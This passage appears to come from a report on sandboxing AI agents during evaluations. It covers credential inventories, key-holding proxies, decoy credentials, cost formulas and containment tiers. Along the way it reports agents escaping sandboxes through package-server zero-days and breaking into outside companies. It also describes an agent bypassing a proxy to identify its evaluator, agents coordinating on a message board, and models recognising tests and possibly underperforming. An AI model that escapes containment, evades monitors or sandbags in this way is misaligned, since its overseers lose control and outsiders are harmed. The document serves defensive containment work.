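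*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the owner, environment, provider, login type, data class, scope, expiry date and replacement method for each connection to an outside service. The list is sensible but covers only the first step, because the system that a credential opens may hold further credentials.

Red Hat (2026) set up OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on a platform that thousands of users share. To be useful, the agent needed access to Kubernetes, the software that manages the platform's containers. But if it could read the secrets in its own section of the platform, it could take the keys for the language models, the token for the gateway and the signing certificate of the proxy that was supposed to control its traffic. An inventory entry reading "can read secrets in its own section" would be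 accurate but would leave out most of the danger.

An inventory therefore has to continue from each credential to the systems that accept it, then to the credentials those systems hold, and so on until nothing new turns up. At the shop, the results are unpleasant:

- The repository token can change the main version of the payment code, which the build system automatically installs on the live website.
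- The cloud role can fetch the build files, but it can also read the company's secrets store, which holds the password for the live customer database.
- The API key belongs to an account with no spending limit, and other teams keep files in that account.

The token, the role and the environment as a whole are now rated high. Replacing the copied customer records with invented ones would achieve little, because the agent could still reach the real ones through the cloud role. Under a similar NIST rule, password files and key-management information need protection that matches the most sensitive information on their system. The natural extension is to give a credential that opens a different system the rating of that system.

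The inventory also includes the payment code itself, which nobody had listed before because the shop had thought of it as the task, not as an asset.

Even a careful inventory will miss credentials exposed on the internet. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Kenney and colleagues cite a count by GitGuardian of about 23.8 million secrets in code uploaded to public GitHub repositories in 2024. Some of those secrets may never have worked, and GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it has an interest in a large number. Still, an agent with open internet access may be able to use credentials that no tester put in its environment.

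### What ordinary responses reveal

Facts about the operator are hard to inventory because they appear in many routine places. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. The researchers blocked the outside network, except for internal proxies to language models, and asked the agent to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it.

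The agent identified the institute from domain names in the network settings and in security certificates, the files that servers present to prove their identity. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in another setting. Hardware identifiers revealed the cloud provider. The agent's own configuration files showed how the institute routed and authenticated its calls to language models. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, and the agent used them to reconstruct an accurate chronology of the institute's research themes.

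UK AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found another way to get the same information. When the researchers added a proxy to hide the institute's internal addresses, the agent bypassed it and again identified the institute from certificates.

None of these facts is a password, but the agent could pass them to an outside service, either because of a prompt injection or through its own reasoning, or use them to find weak points. The agent also worked out that it was in a test, and a model that knows this may behave differently or deliberately score badly. UK AISI points out that removing every detail may not keep a model from recognizing a test, because an empty environment is itself a sign of one.

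The researchers had told the agent to look, so the experiment shows what an agent could find, not how often one would search unprompted. It does weaken Babcock and colleagues' assumption that researchers can control what an AI learns, because here they did not control even what the agent learned about the details of its test environment.

Sometimes the name of the test is itself sensitive. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports on agents playing the games in ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. After an audit found information leaking to the agent, the researchers excluded the affected results and removed the game's real name from files, process arguments, environment variables and API responses. They describe these measures as engineering controls, not proof of security, since an agent might, for example, edit its own configuration to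 turn web search back on.

### Imitations in place of the real thing

The most direct way to lower an environment's sensitivity is to replace anything valuable in it with a worthless imitation. *Position* (2026) tested whether agents would try to steal credentials or data, but its containers held only artificial bait, with no real credentials, services or production systems.

The shop can do the same with its customer records. If it invents the names, addresses and payment histories, disclosure harms nobody and the rating falls to low. However, invented records may not reproduce bugs that appear only with unusual real data, such as a refund on an order placed under a previous tax rate. The shop also has to invent the records from scratch, because lightly altered copies of real ones may still identify people.

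Real services don't accept fake credentials, so if the task requires logging in, the shop also has to build an imitation service. It also has to check whether any fictional names resemble a real company's, as one did in Anthropic's tests.

An answer key has to be real, so the only choice is where to keep it. *ProtoArena* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on network protocols, keeps its checking tools and hidden settings beyond the agent's control and collects evidence outside the agent's writable workspace. The shop's harness can hold the hidden tests until the agent has finished, then copy the repaired code to a fresh container and run the tests there, since the agent could have altered the testing software in its own container. This arrangement stops the agent from reading or changing the answers, but the agent could still derive them from public material, as happened with ExploitGym.

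### Tokens for a single run

When the agent does need a working credential, the shop can issue one that covers a single run and expires soon after. It copies the payment code into a disposable repository that isn't connected to the build system, then creates a token that can write only to that repository and only for two hours. If the token leaks, the shop can revoke it without disrupting anyone else and can see in the logs which run used it. Anthropic does something similar for coding sessions in its cloud. It keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and gives the session a narrower credential for the repository.

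The short lifetime protects mainly against people who find the token later. It protects much less against the agent, which can do harm within an hour, as Claude Mythos 5 did with its malicious package. Narrowing the scope of the shop's token is probably worth more than limiting its lifetime to two hours.

Long runs also need a way to renew their tokens, and the renewal mechanism becomes a target. At OpenAI, a previously unknown flaw in the package server's renewal function let agents turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator credential.

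### Keys that stay outside

The shop's software has to call a language model during the test, so the API key must be real, but it can be kept outside the sandbox. A proxy, a program that passes on network requests, can hold the key and add it to requests after they leave the sandbox.

Docker's *Credentials* explains how this works in Docker's sandboxes. Software in the sandbox sends its request with a placeholder where the key should be. The proxy on the host checks whether it has a key for the destination. If so, it replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. An agent that searches the whole sandbox finds only the placeholder.

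The proxy has to change the request, which it can't do while the traffic is encrypted. Anthropic describes two solutions. The proxy can decrypt each request and encrypt it again, but then the sandbox must trust a certificate that the proxy issues, and some programs ignore proxy settings. Alternatively, the tester can give the agent a tool, such as one for repository commands, and let a service outside the sandbox make the authenticated request. This avoids the decryption but takes more work for each service the agent needs to reach.

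Kenney and colleagues tested such a system in September 2026 by running 16 checks from inside a sandbox. They searched the environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files. They sent requests to three services that echo whatever they receive, to see whether the key would appear. They also sent requests to an unrelated service that should have rejected them. Because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed all these checks, they also made a real request to GitHub. That request succeeded, and the key did not appear anywhere it shouldn't have.

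All 16 checks passed, but the sample is small and the researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the product. They also reported that a request to a different service failed, though without leaking anything, because the system put the key in the wrong part of the message.

The researchers scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, with and without the system, up to a maximum of 25. With the system, the score for a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because hiding a token from the agent does not remove the token's write access.

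A proxy hides the key from the agent but still lets the agent use it. If the shop's proxy attached the engineer's old repository token to every request, the agent could overwrite the payment code without ever reading the token. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who should not have that authority. Yu and colleagues compared four systems that store secrets or attach them to requests, and found that none tied a person's approval to one specific operation.

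Docker's *Isolation layers* gives an example. The private keys that a developer uses to log in to other machines stay on the host, but by default any process in the sandbox can have the host log in or sign data with them. UK AISI's experiment may be another example. The list of a thousand fine-tuned models presumably came back through a proxy that the researchers had approved, since they had closed the other routes.

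The remedy is to approve particular requests, not just destinations. The proxy in *Caging the Agents* limits how many requests an agent can make, where they go and how large they are. Kenney and colleagues would also check the type of request and the exact path. For the shop, the proxy would permit calls to one language model, refuse requests to list or read files in the account, and block further calls once spending reaches a fixed limit.

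Two research designs go further. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) replaces the key with a non-transferable permission to perform narrowly defined actions. The paper presents a prototype and a plan for evaluating it. Yu and colleagues propose a protocol in which the agent describes one operation, an authoriser signs that exact operation, and a separate custodian carries it out with the secret. The software adds less than a millisecond per call. Approval is the greater burden, because an agent in an unattended test may make thousands of calls and nobody wants to sign each one. Another agent can be the authoriser, but then somebody has to trust that agent.

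A proxy also protects only the keys that testers have moved to it. Docker warns that an agent with a read-only view of a repository can still read files the developer never meant to share, including .env files, which often contain passwords. The proxy becomes a valuable target because it holds all the moved keys in one place, so the shop has to add it to the inventory.

### Decoys

A decoy credential looks real, opens nothing of value and raises an alarm when anyone tries to use it. The shop could leave a false administrator password for its live database in a configuration file. No bug fix requires that password, so an attempt to log in with it would strongly suggest that the agent had left its task. OpenAI is adding what it calls deception-based tripwires to its research systems, which would include decoys like this.

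Decoys can shorten the time between an agent's first misstep and the response, but they do not make anything else in the environment less sensitive. They also work only if the agent uses one. It may use a real credential first, or recognise the decoy and conclude that it is in a test. In a capture-the-flag task, where the agent is supposed to find passwords, it may reasonably take a planted one for a clue. The attempt to use a decoy also has to reach a system that can raise the alarm, so a sealed sandbox needs an imitation login service inside it.

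Somebody then has to act on the alarm by stopping the run, as OpenAI's responders did not in June.

### The shop's test after the changes

The shop gives up the cloud role entirely and copies the build files into the container beforehand. With the other changes, its ratings look like this, where each entry is the highest of the three FIPS 199 ratings:

| Resource | On its own | With what it opens | After the changes | What the shop did |
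| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model API key | Low | Moderate | Low | Moved it to a proxy that allows one model and caps spending |
| Repository token | Moderate | High | Low | Issued a two-hour token for a disposable repository |
| Cloud role | Low | High | None | Removed it |
| Customer records | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Invented new ones |
| Answer key | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Kept it in the harness until the agent had finished |
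| Payment code | Not listed | Moderate | Moderate | Removed stray passwords |
| Whole environment | Moderate | High | Moderate | |

The overall rating could not fall below high until both the token and the cloud role changed. Replacing the customer records first, because they looked the most sensitive, would not have lowered it.

The rating is moderate rather than low because the agent must read the payment code to repair it. The shop could run the test on open-source payment software instead, but it would learn less about how the agent handles the shop's own code. It has to decide whether the more informative test is worth the stronger containment that a moderate rating calls for.

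## How much containment does a given sensitivity call for?

The shop's environment was rated moderate, but the shop still has to decide whether to run the agent's code in a container or a virtual machine, how much of the network to close, and how much money to spend on containment. The rules for turning a rating into these decisions mostly predate AI agents, and each needs some adjustment.

### What the attacker can afford

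In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) took one such rule from physical security, which is to compare the effort needed to defeat a mechanism, its work factor, with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ (456,976) possible values. A person who typed a guess every five seconds, day and night, would need about 26 days to try them all, so the password may be adequate against that attacker. It is nearly worthless against a computer that tries a million a second, which would need less than half a second.

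Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the rule applies only imperfectly to computers. Most protection mechanisms can't be defeated by systematic guessing. An attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for an implementation mistake, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take.

The work factor is easy to estimate for some sandboxes. Advanced models that UK AISI prompted to escape frequently broke out of sandboxes with common misconfigurations, such as containers with too many privileges. A badly configured sandbox has a work factor close to zero, however strong the same product would be if set up properly. The work factor of a well-configured system is still hard to estimate, but OpenAI's agents found several zero-days in a commercial package server, so the need to discover an unknown flaw no longer provides much assurance.

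Testers have an advantage over banks because they set the attacker's budget. In ExploitGym, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability. This is legitimate, but a bigger budget is also a reason to recheck the containment. The budget also has to include every agent that can share what it finds, since a limit on each run meant little once OpenAI's agents had a message board.

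### Sensitivity minus clearance

The US Defense Department turned the problem into a subtraction. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), also known as CSC-STD-003-85, is a guide to choosing computers that hold sensitive data and may have users without permission to see all of it. A manager rates the least-cleared user (Rmin) and the most sensitive data (Rmax). In slightly simplified form, the scales are:

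| Rating | Least-cleared user | Most sensitive data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No clearance | Unclassified |
| 1 | May see sensitive unclassified data | Sensitive but unclassified |
| 2 | Confidential | Confidential |
| 3 | Secret | Secret |
| 4 | Top Secret, after a background investigation | Secret, with one category |
| 5 | Top Secret, after a more thorough investigation | Top Secret, or Secret with several categories |
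| 6 | Access to one category | Top Secret, with one category |
| 7 | Access to several categories | Top Secret, with several categories |

A category is an extra restriction, such as a ban on showing the material to foreign nationals. Top Secret data without categories gets a 5 rather than a 4 because its loss would do exceptionally grave damage to national security, while losing Secret data would do serious damage.

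The difference between the two ratings is the risk index:

risk index = Rmax − Rmin

If the user's rating is at least as high as the data's, the index is 0, or 1 if the system holds a category that some users may not see. The manager then looks up the minimum class of system:

| Risk index | Minimum class | What the class offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | C2 | Records what each user does |
| 1 | B1 | Labels data by sensitivity and enforces the labels |
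| 2 | B2 | Addresses covert channels and is relatively resistant to penetration |
| 3 | B3 | Has a security core small enough to analyse, and is highly resistant |
| 4 | A1 | Has the features of B3 and a formally verified design |
| 5 to 7 | None | |

A system that holds Top Secret data (5) and whose least-cleared user has a Secret clearance (3) has an index of 2, so it must be at least class B2. If one user had no clearance, the index would be 5, which the Center considered beyond the technology of the time. Such a system would also need physical, personnel or administrative safeguards.

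These are minimum classes. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) gives two reasons for choosing a higher one: a large amount of data at the highest sensitivity, or many users at the lowest clearance. The index doesn't account for the severity of the threat, because the Center wanted a measure that managers could apply uniformly.

### What clearance could an agent have?

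A security clearance is based on what investigators find out about a person's past, and a new AI model has no comparable past. In 1985, a Top Secret clearance required record searches, written inquiries and interviews with personal contacts, typically covering the previous five years, or fifteen for the more thorough version.

The guide's definition of a user is a reason not to give the agent the clearance of the person who runs it, because users include anyone who receives output or supplies input that no responsible person reliably reviews. The DoD Computer Security Center describes a system with Secret data whose least-cleared users have Confidential clearances, which gives an index of 1. If the system's reports go to uncleared people without a review, those people become indirect users and the index rises to 3.

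By the same reasoning, the users of an agent that reads public web pages include the people who wrote those pages, and they have no clearance. Prompt injection makes this a practical problem, as Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials showed.

Testers could instead let a model earn a clearance through good behaviour in earlier tests. UK AISI did something like this informally when it kept giving newer models open internet access. A good record is weaker evidence about a model than about a person, because it covers only one version of the model and the model may have recognised that it was in a test.

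For now, a rating of 0 seems right for a model under test, since its reliability is often part of what the test is meant to establish. Subtracting 0 leaves the risk index equal to the sensitivity of the data. Software alone would never be enough to contain an agent that could reach Top Secret data or anything comparable.

The guide also sets lower requirements for closed environments, where cleared developers and controlled changes make it unlikely that anyone has planted malicious code. The classes above are for open environments. An agent writes and runs new code throughout a test, so its environment is open no matter how carefully the tester built it.

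The scale is too coarse for the shop. Financial, proprietary and private data all count as sensitive but unclassified, which has a rating of 1. The shop's index is therefore 1 both before and after its clean-up, even though the clean-up removed the agent's route to the live customer database. The guide allows a higher rating where extremely large sums are involved, but the manager has to decide how much higher.

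### How much spending a loss justifies

None of this accounts for cost. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. They start with three quantities: the loss from a breach (λ), the probability that somebody attempts one (t), and the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more (v). They multiply the first two to get L = tλ. In a test environment, t would be the chance that the agent tries to access a guarded resource, and v the chance that an attempt succeeds.

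The firm can spend an extra z dollars to make success less likely. In the simplest version of one of their formulas, the chance of success falls to

v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how well the spending works. If α is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the chance, $200,000 cuts it to a third and $300,000 to a quarter. The firm wants to minimise the sum of its spending and its remaining expected loss:

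total cost = z + vL / (αz + 1)

This is lowest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens when αvL / (αz + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives the best amount to spend:

z* = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

With v = 0.5 and α = 0.00001, the results are:

| L | Expected loss with no extra spending | Best extra spending | Share of expected loss | Remaining chance of success |
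| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 | 0% | 50% |
| $800,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | 25% | 25% |
| $10 million | $5 million | about $607,000 | 12% | 7.1% |
| $40 million | $20 million | about $1.31 million | 6.6% | 3.5% |

Justified spending on extra containment rises more slowly than the loss, because each additional dollar buys less protection than the one before. Four times the loss justifies only a little more than twice the spending. For losses below $200,000, adding to the firm's existing containment costs more than it saves.

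The formula also shows how much lowering sensitivity is worth. Suppose L for the shop was $10 million when the agent could reach the live database and website, and is $600,000 now that it can leak only the payment code. The best extra spending drops from about $607,000 to $73,000. Total cost, including the remaining expected loss, drops by about $1.07 million, so the clean-up would have been worth doing for any amount below that. Most of its steps, such as replacing a token, cost very little.

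In this version of the formula, the best amount to spend never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. For the two broad families of formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied, it stays below 1/e, or about 37%. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a review of their model, reports that mathematicians have since extended the 37% limit to many other formulas and other researchers have found cases where it fails.

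More vulnerability does not always justify more spending. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of breach-probability functions, very vulnerable information becomes so expensive to protect that the best choice is to spend nothing on it. Their example is a planned business sale that too many people already know about. ExploitGym's answers were similarly hard to protect because people could derive them from published code.

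Several of the assumptions fit test environments badly. Gordon and Loeb treat spending as smooth, with no fixed costs, but moving from containers to virtual machines is one large step. They also assume the firm cannot influence t, the chance of an attempt, whereas testers can lower it, for instance by removing impossible tasks or giving the agent a way to quit.

Containment can also make a system less useful. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly secure but useless. A tester who seals a sandbox completely may lose the information the test was supposed to provide, and z should include that loss as well as the money spent on machines.

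### Ten thousand chances to fail

A laboratory rarely runs a test once. If each run has the same small chance p of a containment failure, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Anthropic's July review, the failure rate was six in 141,006 runs. At that rate, 1,000 runs have about a 4% chance of at least one failure, 10,000 runs about 35%, and 100,000 runs nearly 99%. The rate is only illustrative, because it comes from a faulty setup.

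The amount of spending that is justified can depend on whether a team calculates expected loss for one run or for all of them. Suppose a failure would cost $10 million. At the same rate, the expected loss from a single run is about $430, and with α = 0.00001 the Gordon–Loeb formula justifies no extra spending. Over 10,000 runs, the expected loss from a first failure is about $3.5 million, and the formula justifies spending about $489,000. The second calculation is the right one because one sandbox design serves all the runs. A team that approves each run separately can therefore spend too little on containment, even if each decision looks sensible.

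To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs below 1%, the tester needs a failure rate of about one in a million per run. Testing alone can hardly establish this, because even with no failures, it would take roughly three million runs to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

Using two barriers is an easier way to reach a very low failure rate than perfecting one. If each fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, both fail in the same run once in a million. OpenAI now argues for overlapping, independent controls on similar grounds, since a group of agents would have to defeat all of them at once. Independence is hard to achieve because a permitted service, such as OpenAI's package server, can undermine a barrier that looks separate.

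Runs are also not independent. One wrong network setting exposes every run that uses it, and OpenAI's agents passed their discoveries on. For a given average failure rate, such clustering usually makes a completely clean series of runs more likely, but it also makes the bad series much worse. A few hundred clean runs are therefore less reassuring than they would be if the runs were independent.

### Schemes in use

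Organisations that test agents mostly choose containment from a set of levels rather than using a formula. UK AISI's Engineering Playbook, its published guide to building evaluation infrastructure, devotes one of its five layers to isolation that matches the risk of the work. The institute's sandboxing protocol helps testers choose a level and treats tools, host and network as separate axes. UK AISI also offers three plugins for Inspect. Docker Compose is the easy way to start, Kubernetes handles more complex environments, and Proxmox provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

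Rating containment on separate axes makes it harder to overlook a weak barrier because another is strong. In July 2026, UK AISI's own cyber ranges had a highly secure host but an open internet connection, so a single label such as "high security" would have been badly misleading about the connection.

METR has two containment levels, strict and standard. A tester can run an evaluation at the strict level and still let the sandbox reach the entire internet. A tester can also allow a service that needs a graphics processor, which then runs as an ordinary container without the usual barrier to the host's kernel. METR documents both exceptions, but someone who reads only "strict" in a report would not know about them.

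Other parts of METR's design are worth copying. A task cannot grant itself network access at the strict level. If a required control is unavailable, the evaluation does not start unless the tester has explicitly allowed an exception. A tester can raise the level for one task in a set but cannot lower it below the set's level.

Since its July break-out, OpenAI has been introducing a common baseline for its research systems and a stricter tier for high-risk or untrusted work. The baseline restricts outgoing connections to a small set of approved destinations. In the stricter tier, the agent's code must run in a virtual-machine sandbox, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and an independent one around the wider cluster. The code has no direct or transitive internet access, apart from a cached service for work that needs it. OpenAI designed the system assuming that any one machine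 or service might fail, including through an undiscovered flaw.

Two tiers are easy to administer, but how well they work depends a lot on who decides that a workload is high-risk, and when. The spreadsheet task that first led an OpenAI agent to attack the package server in May had nothing to do with hacking, so a rule based on the test's subject would probably have put it in the lower tier.

RAND, a US research organisation, takes a different approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels describe the attackers that a developer's defences should stop:

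- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals looking for easy opportunities
- SL3: cybercrime groups and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations
- SL5: the same organisations' highest-priority operations

This is the work factor again, except that it ranks attackers instead of estimating the cost of an attack. It suits model weights, because a tester can ask who would want to steal them. An agent under test is harder to rank. It resembles an insider, since the tester has already let it in, but OpenAI's agents also found zero-days, which one wouldn't expect of an ordinary employee. Weights that are safe from outside thieves at some level may not be equally safe from an agent running next to them.

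### An illustration with three tiers

The table below illustrates how these ideas combine. It is not a published standard, and the percentages are arbitrary. To rate an environment, the tester follows every credential to what it opens and takes the highest rating found.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest rating | Low | Moderate | High |
| Example | Public code and invented records | The shop's payment code | Unreleased model weights, or a credential that can create others |
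| Tools | Those the task needs | The same, with separate approval for any that run outside the sandbox | The same as tier 2, with a person able to stop the run at once |
| Host | A container without special privileges, on a host that holds nothing rated higher | A virtual machine or a comparable barrier | A virtual machine on hardware that no other team shares |
| Network | Closed, except for named sites the task needs | Closed, except for restricted internal services | No direct or transitive internet access, with two independent controls |
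| If a control is missing | The tester decides and records why | A named senior person decides | The run does not start |
| Acceptable chance of any failure in the whole series of runs | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Every axis must meet the standard for the environment's tier. A tester who wants an exception on one axis must request it explicitly. A longer series of runs or a more capable agent may call for a higher tier even if the environment's contents stay the same.

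Low sensitivity can justify weaker prevention when the tester can undo the loss. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a principle from physical security in which a reliable record of a compromise replaces a stronger barrier. An army that knows the enemy has seen its battle plan can write another, and a tester who knows an agent has read the hidden tests can write new ones. But nobody can undo a leak of model weights, however quickly it is detected.

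The shop falls in tier 2. The formula justified about $73,000 of extra spending, so if a suitable virtual machine and a closed network cost less than that, buying them satisfies both rules. If they cost $200,000, the shop should probably test on open-source payment software in tier 1, or look for a cheaper way to meet the standard. Ignoring the tier would be a mistake, because the $73,000 depends on guesses about v and α.

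### When nobody knows the odds

The result depends heavily on those guesses. For an L of $10 million, the formula gave $607,000. If v is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the answer is about $124,000. If v was right but spending is only a tenth as effective as assumed, the answer is about $1.24 million. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that no simple procedure exists for determining the probabilities. For a new model in a new environment, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten would not be surprising.

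The formula is still useful for comparisons. Suppose a stronger sandbox costs $50,000 more over a series of runs and a failure would cost $10 million. The stronger sandbox is worth buying if it lowers the chance of a failure in the series by more than half a percentage point. People may be confident that removing a known weakness lowers the chance by more than that, even if they cannot say whether the chance is 2% or 20%.

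Gordon and Loeb's formula does not apply when the loss could be catastrophic. It assumes a firm that cares only about average losses, and so treats a guaranteed loss of $1 million as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. A firm that would not survive losing $1 billion cannot sensibly treat the two as equal. Gordon and Loeb therefore exclude catastrophic losses, along with the protection of national and public assets. The theft of a frontier model, or an agent loose in a hospital's systems, could fall outside their formula's scope.

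A tester can instead limit the worst outcome without estimating how likely it is. Anthropic describes the engineering question for agents as how to cap the "blast radius", the damage an agent could do if everything went wrong. It judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high for release in April 2026. In a test environment, a cap might be a token that works on only one disposable repository or a spending limit that the agent cannot raise.

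Sometimes no cap is low enough. The 1985 guide covers this case better than the formula does, because its table has rows where no class of system is adequate. A set of tiers should also include a level where no containment is adequate, and a tester who reaches it should remove the resource, find another way to run the test, or not run it.

### When somebody else bears the loss

The formula also leaves out losses to other organisations and individuals. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension by Gordon and colleagues that adds these external losses to the firm's private losses.

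Suppose a failure would cost the shop $10 million and its customers and other companies $30 million. The shop's own loss justifies spending about $607,000, but the total loss of $40 million justifies about $1.31 million. A shop that considers only its own loss would spend less than half of what it should, even if its numbers were all correct. Lawsuits and lost business may shift some of the outside loss back onto the shop, but only if someone discovers the failure and traces it to the test.

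The gap is largest for an environment that holds little of value, like the ones Irregular built for Anthropic. If the tester's own loss would be below $200,000, the formula with the same v and α gives zero extra spending. Including an outside loss of $10 million raises that to at least $607,000, all of it to protect people who have no say in how the tester configures the sandbox.

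## Does an environment with nothing valuable inside need strong containment?

In its July 2026 statement, Anthropic argued that an advanced agent is a substantial threat even in an environment with no access to sensitive information. Spending $607,000 to contain a set of invented companies looks absurd if only the contents of the environment count, because nobody loses money when an agent breaks into a fictional bank. Anthropic acknowledged that a range of fictional scenarios may appear low-risk for this reason, but said that developers now have to think about the threat differently.

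### Why the older view made sense

People who enter capture-the-flag contests often play on laptops with an ordinary internet connection. The organisers can rely on them to know the difference between attacking a contest target and committing a crime. Early AI agents had less judgement but also much less skill. Anthropic's cyber evaluations began in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 40 capture-the-flag challenges. An agent that can't finish a contest puzzle is unlikely to get far against a real company.

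Inventing the targets was also a safety measure, much as it was when the online shop replaced its customer records with fictional ones. Testers who did this had dealt with the risk they could see.

UK AISI admits it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow open internet access, though that decision may have been right for earlier models. The risk came from the agent, so it could grow while the environment stayed the same. UK AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete unaided was doubling every few months, so a judgement made in one round of tests could be out of date by the next.

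The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges, where the agents' whole job was to attack.

### The argument for strong containment

The argument starts from the claim that a capable agent can harm outsiders, which takes less skill than one might expect. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the agents found no complex flaws and got in by basic means, such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. The internet has many badly defended systems, and an agent can try thousands of them.

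It then adds that the usual restraints are missing, because testers deliberately switch off the filters and tell the agent to attack something. An agent filling in a spreadsheet would have to come up with the idea of hacking by itself, whereas an agent in a capture-the-flag task is given that idea at the start. Only the model's training is left to keep the attack within bounds.

The remaining premise is that the value at risk includes everything the agent can reach. A sealed range puts nothing outside at risk, however capable the agent is, but a range that is reliably sealed against a capable agent already has strong containment. Developers can also be wrong about whether a range is sealed, as Anthropic was about its own.

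The agent needs its own rating because what it can reach depends partly on its ability. Adding outside systems to the inventory and rating them along with the contents works only for known routes. In May 2026, an inventory of OpenAI's test environment would have included a package server that fetched public software, which sounds harmless. Agents exploited flaws in the server to get onto the internet, and no list of contents and connections would have shown that they could.

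### The two-rating rule

The revised rule uses two ratings, each low (1), moderate (2) or high (3). S is the sensitivity of the contents, including whatever their credentials open. C is the capability of the agent as configured. Containment follows the more demanding of the two:

tier = max(S, C)

The three tiers illustrated earlier range from an ordinary container with a mostly closed network (tier 1) to a virtual machine on unshared hardware with two independent network controls (tier 3). Using the higher rating matters because an average would let an empty environment's low rating offset a dangerous agent's high one, which is roughly the mistake testers made in 2026.

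Like the tiers, the rule is an illustration and not a published standard. UK AISI already considers both capability and stakes case by case, but has no fixed way of combining them. OpenAI's plan to apply extra safeguards to higher-risk workloads comes close to the rule.

A workable scale for C asks what the agent could do to a stranger's system if it tried:

| Rating | The agent as configured | Example |
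| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Could not break into even a badly defended system | A small, older model limited to 50 messages |
| Moderate | Could break into a badly defended system, but working safeguards would probably stop it | A released coding agent with its filters on |
| High | Could break into such a system with only its training to restrain it, or could find unknown flaws in a better one | An unreleased model in a cyber test with its filters off |

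The scale deliberately leaves out a model's inclination to misbehave. Anthropic says that its audits before release did not warn it of misalignment this severe, so even if a new model seems well behaved, a tester should still hesitate to lower a rating for that reason.

### Capability as configured

The same model can deserve different ratings in different tests, depending partly on which safeguards are active. Anthropic says the cyber classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents the company disclosed in July, and that the automatic review in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

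The token budget matters because it limits how much text a model can produce and so how long it can work. Anthropic's incidents came from runs with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it turned to the real company. The internal research model began breaking into other people's machines after about 770 actions, and Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package after about 1,400. A limit of 700 actions would have ended all three runs before any break-in, but Mythos 5 would already have been on the internet, looking for money to pay for a phone number.

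A model's persistence depends partly on its training. OpenAI's internal research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents. The research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a tester who rated them by size alone would have missed a difference in training that probably mattered.

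The rating should also account for the number of runs. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and about 1,200 of them joined the message board. A trial with 20 agents could easily have revealed no problems. In the full series, one agent set up the main board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours.

Testers can adjust most of these settings, but doing so often weakens the test. UK AISI has found that raising the limits on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, so a tester measuring the most a model can do can't keep the limit low. The shop isn't measuring a maximum, so it can set a modest limit and leave the filters on.

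Under this rule, switching the shop to open-source payment software would no longer be enough to move the test from tier 2 to tier 1. The switch would lower the sensitivity of the contents, but the filtered, released agent would still be rated moderate. The shop would also need a less capable agent or tighter limits on the one it has.

### Four combinations

| Contents | Agent | Example | Tier | What to do first |
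| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Student puzzles and a small, older model | 1 | Use an ordinary container and close the network |
| High | Low | A weak coding model with a route to the shop's live database | 3 | Remove the credentials |
| Low | High | Fictional companies and an unreleased model with its filters off | 3 | Close every route out |
| High | High | The same model on a cluster that holds its own weights | At least 3 | Separate the agent from the weights |

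A weak agent with access to valuable resources is still dangerous, because leaking a secret takes no hacking skill. In Anthropic's exercise with the planted request, Claude only had to read a file and send its contents. But this combination is usually the easiest to fix. Once the shop has replaced its token and removed the cloud role, the rating and the tier both fall.

A capable agent in an environment with nothing valuable is harder to deal with, because the tester can't reduce the risk by removing anything. The tester can restrict the agent, which makes the measurement somewhat less informative, or pay for containment. The money should go mainly to controlling network access, although this has drawbacks when a task needs live tools. The host needs securing too, because an agent that escapes onto a connected host has another way out. The tester can save money on measures that protect only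 the environment's contents.

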